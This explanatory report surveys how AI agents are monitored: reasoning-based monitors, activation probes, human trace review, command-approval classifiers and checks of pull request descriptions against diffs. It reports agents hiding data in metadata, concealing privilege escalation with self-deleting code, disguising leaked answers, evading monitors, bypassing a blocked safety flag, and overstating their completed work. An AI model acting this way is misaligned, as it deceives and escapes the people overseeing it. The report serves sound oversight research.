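Here *R* is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint can account for, and π is the share in which the monitor detects the hint's influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes OpenAI's composite score, which combines this sensitivity with two terms for specificity. Bürger and colleagues leave specificity out because this kind of experiment can rarely show that a hint had no influence. Even when the answer stays the same, the hint may have affected the reasoning.

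In both the 2025 and 2026 runs, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. Scores generally rose as the reasoning grew longer. A longer text has more places where a plan can appear, so a developer who wants a monitorable agent may have to let it reason for longer than the task requires.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both. Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths when the monitor had access only to the reasoning. It also scored lower when the monitor had access to everything, the setup OpenAI uses to monitor Astra. It scored higher when the monitor had only the actions.

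Most of the drop came from short reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing before it acted, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal, longer length, though some of it remained. In health questions, an intervention concerning a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the intervention. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not take this wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but it leaves a monitor with less evidence whether or not it was deliberate.

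Astra's better action-only score is only partly reassuring. In two tests, its final answers cited the intervention more often. But in a test where both models smuggled the same confidential figures into a document, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler places such as image metadata and the first letters of lines. Astra scored better in that test because it hid the figures badly, and a more skilful successor could easily lose that advantage.

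OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts, but not deliberately poor work in safety research, which could also come from a lack of ability. For such work, the likelihood ratio of the actions is close to 1, and the reasoning is the only part of the transcript that might raise it. The decline is therefore more serious in these cases, where reasoning is most useful. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, mostly against monitors that saw only the reasoning.

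The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, yet Astra's control over its own reasoning text grew as training continued. Training can also reduce monitorability without targeting the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a flawed reward as one way this can happen, and mentions that it can also happen because the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward.

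Models with more control over their reasoning text are not always harder to monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those better at leaving things out of their reasoning sometimes scored lower on monitorability, while those better at adding phrases or changing style mostly scored higher. Earlier work that they cite found that control increases with model size, so it is worth tracking which kind of control larger models gain.

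Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all now publish some comparison of monitors with and without access to reasoning, but Davies and Bearman found that the tasks, conditions and metrics differ too much to show whose models' reasoning helps monitors most. As of autumn 2026, reading the reasoning still helps, but in OpenAI's tests it helps less with Astra than with the model before it.

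### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reasoning is useful by these scores if a monitor can predict behaviour from it. Faithfulness is a stricter test that requires the text to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Critics of reasoning monitors object that a model can write a plausible argument that leaves out what determined its answer.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download). Both often failed to mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reports acknowledgment rates as low as 25 percent.

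The measured rates depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues reported 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8 percent. Its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Young cites another comparison in which changing only the classifier moved the rate by up to 30 percentage points. Even at the higher rate, about one in four influenced answers came with no acknowledgment, so reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is poor evidence that there was none.

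For an agent, a planted instruction works much like a hint. The backup agent, for example, reads a web page and copies the project to an address given there. If its reasoning mentions the new address but not the page, a monitor that sees only the reasoning may assume the address is the user's. A monitor that also sees the tool calls can find the page. Tool results can also be false. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, agents altered tool results but not their own reasoning.

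Reading a model's reasoning can also make a monitor less accurate. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gave a small monitor a set of written principles and a model's final answer, first without the model's reasoning and then with it. In some cases the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone but judged the same response compliant after reading the reasoning. These cases became more common over training, as the model wrote more justifications for what it was going to do anyway. Passing uncertain cases to a larger model doesn't solve this, because the small monitor isn't uncertain about the cases it gets wrong this way. A reviewer could run an action-only monitor alongside the full one and check the cases where they disagree.

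### Tasks too hard to do without reasoning

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argued that the failures in the hint experiments came from questions a model could answer without written reasoning. The model had already settled on an answer internally, and the text only justified it. They argued that when a task is too hard for that, the model has to work through it in writing, where a monitor can follow the reasoning. In their own tests, using tasks that needed reasoning, they found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

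Bürger and colleagues accept the distinction but find it too coarse, because a task can require written reasoning even when the influence a monitor is looking for does not. In their example, a model making a medical diagnosis may have to write out the steps for converting laboratory values into familiar units. It may then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, so the effect of age never has to appear in the written steps.

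To test this, they selected cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the target answer without reasoning, which rules out an answer settled beforehand. They then added or removed a patient attribute and used the formula above to measure how much the rate of that answer changed. In a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The experiments covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and used harmless tasks, so they don't measure how often harmful agents omit such influences from their reasoning. The results still refute the claim that reasoning is always revealing when a model needs it to reach an answer.

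Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower version, which they have not tested, in which monitoring should work if the harmful part itself takes enough consecutive steps of reasoning. This seems the right way to divide the cases. An agent that has to invent a way into a locked server probably has to write about it at some length, but one that only has to choose between two upload addresses can do so without writing anything about the choice, even during a long and difficult job.

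OpenAI's results are consistent with this. It found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concluded that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. But it found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The reply by Emmons and colleagues therefore applies to a shrinking set of tasks, which developers would need to remeasure for each new model.

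### Raw reasoning and summaries

Providers of the leading models have reasons to withhold raw reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Many users therefore see only a summary or a short explanation. Davies and Bearman recommend that qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators, get the raw text.

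No published experiment appears to measure how much worse a monitor does with a provider's summary than with the raw reasoning. The loss could be small if the summariser can recognise the evidence a monitor needs. It could also be nearly total, because that evidence is often a single remark in thousands of words about something else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that findings about raw reasoning may not hold for a short generated explanation.

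The closest evidence compares reasoning text with visible answers rather than with actions. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with misleading hints of six kinds and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 percent, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The reasoning-only share varied widely between models. It was 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

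The 55.4 percent figure is rough. Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. Some models would also have picked the same wrong answer without a hint. Still, there were almost no cases in the other direction, so answers almost certainly leave out much of what the reasoning contains. A summary written from the reasoning might keep either more or less of it than an answer does.

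Lack of access to reasoning text already limits some evaluations. The evaluation group Apollo Research measured how often Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. At one reasoning setting, Astra did so in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not make the more useful comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's direct predecessor, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

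A reviewer may not be able to follow raw reasoning text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, in a recent report on agents that interfered with monitoring, printed plain-language interpretations next to the original reasoning. This format is sensible because readers can understand the interpretation and check it against what the model wrote.

### Evidence from inside the model

Because a model's reasoning text may omit what drove an action, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each token. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) compared text and activations on 1,995 calls to the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, some of which leaked a secret. Two language models read the reasoning and estimated whether a leak would follow. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, used the activations from the same tokens. Each detector's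 score was the probability that it ranked a leaking call above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The text monitors scored 0.60 and 0.36, and the probe scored 0.93.

That gap probably overstates the probe's advantage. The researchers cut off the reasoning text where the secret appeared, so that the text monitors could not simply spot it, but a real reviewer would see that part. They had also trained the probe, but not the text monitors, on labelled examples of this kind of leak. Such a probe is harder to build for harm that nobody has labelled yet.

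Anthropic used more general tools in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into thousands of "features", and researchers name each feature after the kind of text that triggers it. An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that its descriptions can include false details and puts more trust in concepts that recur at several points in a text.

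In one case, Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked value without reporting the leak. It also widened the confidence interval around the value, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

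A log of actions would show a careless query and a plausible estimate, but it would not prove that the query led to the estimate. The reasoning text supplies most of the missing information, including the purpose of the wider interval. Activations added evidence about timing. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the query, which supports the view that the search was an accident. Features linked to cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. When the model wrote that it had acted unintentionally, features linked to rationalising theft were active, so Anthropic suspected that the excuse was partly insincere. As the model chose the interval, features for avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer's description included a need to avoid looking as if the model knew the true value.

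The tools added more information in a second case, where the model's written explanation seemed innocent. An early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with higher privileges. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which a reviewer could accept. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the removal, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The agreement between the two tools makes it much more likely that the model was concealing its actions, although their evidence is not independent because both draw on the same activations.

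Feature names also don't reliably predict what a model will do. When Anthropic artificially strengthened a feature it had named "unsafe and risky code" while the model was searching for login credentials, the model often refused to continue. Such a feature may help a model recognise danger as well as accompany dangerous behaviour, so an alarm based on it would also flag models that are about to refuse. Anthropic's large-scale search flagged transcripts in which a feature reached the top 1 percent of its usual range. A threshold like that is bound to flag many harmless transcripts, and staff used a model to group the results before reading the most worrying ones.

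In a third case, the tools gave conflicting evidence about intent. A safety filter stopped the model from adding a flag to a script to switch off permission checks. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the flag later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this, but the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

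## People checking computer-use traces and approving commands

Most people who oversee an agent either read a list of its steps after it has finished or are prompted to approve or reject its next command. They never look at its activations or system calls. Both methods depend on people noticing when something is wrong, but experiments in 2026 found that they often don't.

### Reading the full trace

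The most detailed evidence on reading traces comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser much as a person would. The agent's trace contains a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

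In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, so they had to switch between them. The agent had to put a pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task ended in error, as did 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

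The errors were small but changed the result. In six aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log entry saying that three items had gone into the cart, but the cart contained two. Reading the log more closely would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

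Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### What shorter traces leave out

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
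- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, ticked off the requirements that the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions it had made.

Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished tasks with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong. The full trace stayed available next to the summary.

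| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

These figures are a weak basis for ranking the designs. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones, and the gap between 39 and 65 percent amounts to about six judgements. Participants' reasons are more useful. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows a series of sensible steps but not the error inside one of them. The specification left out the order of events, and some participants felt lost without it and went back to the full trace. Participants went back eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice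 with the citations.

A trace detailed enough to expose an error is therefore too long for most people to check, and a summary short enough to read tends to include the plan but omit the choices made along the way. Some choices are hard to find even in the full trace. On the aquarium's website, a visitor has to tick a box to claim the resident price. The agent never ticked it, so the action log has no entry for it. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page of its website, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user *was* a resident. It seems to have taken whichever path needed less work. Whoever writes the summary can list such an assumption only if they know what else the agent could have done.

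Participants praised the lists of assumptions and used them to find errors. They also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which the other two designs didn't show.

### More confidence and the same missed errors

The third study compared an improved specification with the ordinary trace, using 12 new participants. The new interface put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshot. A requirement got a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

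Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so they caught no more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 on average with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace, on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. These estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it. The study could also easily have missed a moderate gain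 in accuracy.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had filled in the interface by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. A summary made only from a trace repeats the trace's false statements and makes them more convincing. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in everyday use, where people may well catch fewer than 13 wrong answers in 24.

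### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents often ask for permission before they act, which in principle gives a person a chance to prevent harm. In its most cautious mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands or edits files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

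A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 99 out of 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent of the prompts. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do not click "yes" to everything. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed the command but not its effect on files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

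The result is called approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be loosely monitoring the whole session instead of checking each command.

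Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and did not know what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

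The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they probably approved commands more readily than a developer would on a live system. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. A study of real sessions offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

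### What the classifier reads

In auto mode, Claude Code lets read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a second language model. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, after Claude Code has removed the agent's own prose and the tools' output.

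The prose is removed because the agent could use it to argue for its own action. It might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files definitely belonged to the agent. Even if this were an honest mistake, the classifier would be relying on a claim from the agent it is supposed to check. Tool results are a risk because they can contain instructions planted by an attacker. For example, an agent might read a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and then try to send them. The classifier never sees the file and doesn't need to, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

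In Anthropic's tests of other input combinations, adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier do worse on a set of cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. It therefore also needs the user's messages, which show what the user authorised.

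Monitors have been found to do better when they can read an agent's chain of thought. Anthropic treats reading the reasoning and reviewing actions as complementary checks, because a review of actions can stop a dangerous command even when the reasoning looks innocent.

Because tool results are withheld from the classifier, it often can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. The classifier's documentation describes similar cases. An agent can run a command to check whether a code repository is public, but the classifier receives only the command, not its output. An agent may also try to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the classifier blocks this if the value came only from earlier output, because it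 can't verify what the command would delete. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

Anthropic has gradually used trusted software to restore some of the classifier's context. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the repository and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information about whether code is being uploaded to a public destination. Anthropic made these additions in a round of improvements after Apollo Research attacked the system with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Having trusted software supply context is better than letting the agent describe the situation, but it works only for facts that the developers thought to look up. Anthropic has also begun to run the review on its own servers, and the documentation describes the restricted inputs only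 for requests that Claude Code itself sends.

OpenAI chose differently for Codex, its coding agent, whose reviewer typically receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs along with the user's messages and the tool calls. It reviews only actions that would leave a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to review and 7 were refused. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped, but in tests, human and automated attackers sometimes misled it into approving a command.

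In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. These results don't show which reviewer inputs are better, because most of the difference came from the agents. With no reviewer, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03 percent against Sol.

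### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic published error rates on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
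| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms about twentyfold but roughly triples the misses. The measured miss rate of 17 percent is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed.

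If the false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent per call and errors are independent, a session with 25 reviewed calls has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. Each wrongful block does little harm, however, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It found something that resembled approval and did not check whether it covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version worth the extra false alarms.

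In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this difficulty with 128 requests to delete, cancel or restart something. Many of the requests were vague about which items the user meant, and the authorised targets were placed next to similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81 percent). In 51 of these, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, a kind of edit that the classifier does not review. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel another job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job's entry from a file. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, and it wrongly blocked 22 of 69 safe ones.

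Ji and colleagues stress that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose hard cases. Their setup also made file edits more likely, since the usual command was sometimes missing and the job records were in the project folder. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, the test shows how much an error rate can change when requests are ambiguous, and people often give agents ambiguous requests.

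### What a reviewer of the backup would need to see

An approval prompt for the backup would show the user only the command, which includes "offsite" but not the server's address. The user asked for a backup, so even an attentive user would almost certainly approve it.

By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies, and it treats any other destination as a possible leak. It would probably block the honest backup until somebody added the company's storage to the list of trusted services. If that entry is only "offsite," with no address, the classifier would also let the stranger's version through. It should do better when the agent takes an address from a web page and adds it as a new destination. The address appears in a tool call but in none of the user's messages, so the classifier can block the upload without reading the page.

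A person could decide the case from a short screen, as long as software other than the agent filled it in. With invented details for the stranger's version, it might contain:

| Shown to the reviewer | Source |
|---|---|
| "Offsite" currently means 203.0.113.24 | Rclone's settings file |
| This address replaced another one today at 09:40 | The file's edit history |
| Owner unknown, not on the approved list, no earlier uploads | Company records and network logs |
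| 1,400 files, 60 million bytes, including a list of customer passwords | The archive |
| The user asked for a backup but named no destination | The user's request, compared with the command |

The last row states the kind of assumption that participants in the trace studies found useful. The third row should read "unknown" where facts are missing, because a green tick next to "backup destination found" would be accurate but would make the reviewer more confident without good reason. Showing the screen only for new or recently changed destinations would also help, since a reviewer who sees it before every nightly backup will soon stop reading it.

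The screen would not stop the employee who is leaving for a competitor if that employee is the one looking at it. Somebody else would have to give approval, such as the administrator who maintains the list of destinations.

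## Pull request descriptions compared with the code they describe

Many developers let a coding agent finish its work and then review its pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, rather than approve each command. The agent writes the pull request's title and description, while the version-control software computes the diff, a list of the changes, from the files. A reviewer can therefore check the agent's account of its work against a record the agent did not write.

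### Three kinds of diff

A line diff, the standard view on sites such as GitHub, lists the lines removed and added. A syntax-tree diff parses both versions into grammatical parts, such as conditions and function calls, and compares those, so it ignores most layout changes. A behavioural diff lists the inputs for which the two versions behave differently.

Suppose a function returns salary records, and its first lines turn away anybody who is not an administrator. An agent changes one character:

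```
- if user.role != "admin":
+ if user.role == "admin":
      raise PermissionDenied()
```

The new version blocks administrators and shows the salaries to everyone else. In a second pull request, the agent corrects the misspelt function name "get_salry" in the 300 lines that contain it. The program then behaves as before, as long as no outside program still uses the old name.

| | One-character edit | 300-line rename |
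|---|---|---|
| Line diff | 1 line removed, 1 added | 300 lines removed, 300 added |
| Syntax-tree diff | 1 comparison operator replaced | 300 names replaced |
| Behavioural diff | Administrators locked out, all others let in | No difference |

The length of a diff is a poor guide to its importance. If the agent puts both edits into one pull request, only one of the 301 changed lines is dangerous, and the title "Fix spelling of get_salary" accurately describes the other 300.

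"Semantic diff" properly means a behavioural diff. Jackson and Ladd used the term in 1994 for a tool that, according to *CDDiff* (2014), summarised how two versions of a procedure differed in their observable inputs and outputs. Some current products with "semantic" in their names compare only syntax trees, so they can't show a reviewer who gained access to the salaries.

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so practical tools usually rely on tests. *SemaDiff* (2026) describes a tool that finds unchanged code that calls the changed parts, generates tests for that code, runs them on both versions and compares the results. One test with an ordinary user's account would expose the reversed check. A change that takes effect only for one user name would probably go undetected, because a generated test is unlikely to include that name.

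A behavioural difference may also be intended, so *Testora* (2025) compares it with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. If the new behaviour does not fit these texts, the tool returns "unintended" and a test that exposes the difference. Otherwise, it returns "intended". ORION, the tool in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026), similarly works out the expected change from the title, the description and a summary of the diff. These comparisons help catch accidental changes. But if the agent that reversed the check also wrote "open salary records to all staff", the change would fit its description, which would not show whether anybody had asked for it.

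### How often descriptions and code disagree

The main study of this question is by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They took 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents from AIDev, a public dataset, limiting themselves to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They scored each description for consistency with its diff:

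$$s=0.3\,s_{\text{scope}}+0.4\,s_{\text{files}}+0.3\,s_{\text{task}}$$

The first part of the score measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The second measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, and the third measures whether the wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as high inconsistency. For example, if a description mentions new tests but the agent changed no test file, the second part could fall to 0. With the other two parts perfect, the score would then be 0.6, just low enough to count.

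The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent. To calibrate it, two of the researchers had read 600 pull requests by hand. By their judgement, 74 percent of the flagged descriptions were misaligned, and the score flagged 55 percent of all misaligned ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, it would contain about 550 misaligned descriptions, or 2.4 percent. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

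The score also does not account for what the code does, so the pull request that hides a reversed access check among 300 spelling corrections would probably pass if its description were a suitable length.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 pull requests they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4 percent, the description listed changes that the agent had not made, which they call "phantom changes". Another 22.0 percent left out significant changes, and 18.8 percent had placeholder or boilerplate text. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents described a plan and never carried it out. Many phantom changes may therefore be unfinished plans rather than fabrications. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and phantom changes made up 74 percent of its misaligned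 cases.

Maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of the flagged pull requests and 80.0 percent of the rest. Much of that gap is due to Copilot, because maintainers merged only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62 percent and 82 percent. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were flagged and 16.0 hours if they were not, but only 115 flagged ones were accepted, most of them from OpenAI's Codex. Flagging was still associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

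These figures can't show that a bad description causes a rejection, because a pull request that describes work the agent never did may be rejected for the missing work. They also can't separate mistakes from deception. Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with diffs, and a mismatch would look the same whether the agent lost track of its work or meant to mislead. A description can also serve a harmful purpose without being false, as with the bland commit messages that agents put on malicious changes in the Hugging Face intrusion.

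*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, and the agents scored slightly higher on four measures of similarity between description and diff. But the study left out rejected pull requests, where Gong and colleagues found most of the inconsistency. Similarity is also a weak test of truth, because the description "only administrators can read salaries" resembles code with the check reversed about as closely as it resembles the original. When Gong and colleagues used a similarity model to detect inconsistency, it flagged 60 percent of all pull requests, and only 8 percent of its flags in the hand-read sample were right.

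### Agents' reports checked claim by claim

The rate of false statements is far higher when researchers check each claim against the transcript. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. These were progress and completion reports, not pull request descriptions. The standard was also stricter, because a claim counted as unfaithful if it went beyond what the agent's records established, even if it might have been true. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

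Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update was unchanged. Another ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the output line with the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

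The errors tend to overstate success in other tests too. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A reviewer with little time should therefore check claims of success first. The pattern does not show whether the agents intended to deceive, because training that rewards apparent completion could produce it without such intent.

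The problem appears in more than one collection of sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. In 22.6 percent of them, the agent had inaccurately reported its own work. That share grew over time, although the episodes became less common overall.

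A second model can find many of these errors if it has the transcript. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the patterns they had identified. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When the same model was given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. The patterns and the test reports came from different sessions in the same collection, so the detector might do worse elsewhere. It also cannot help a reviewer who receives only the description and the diff.

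### More code for each reviewer

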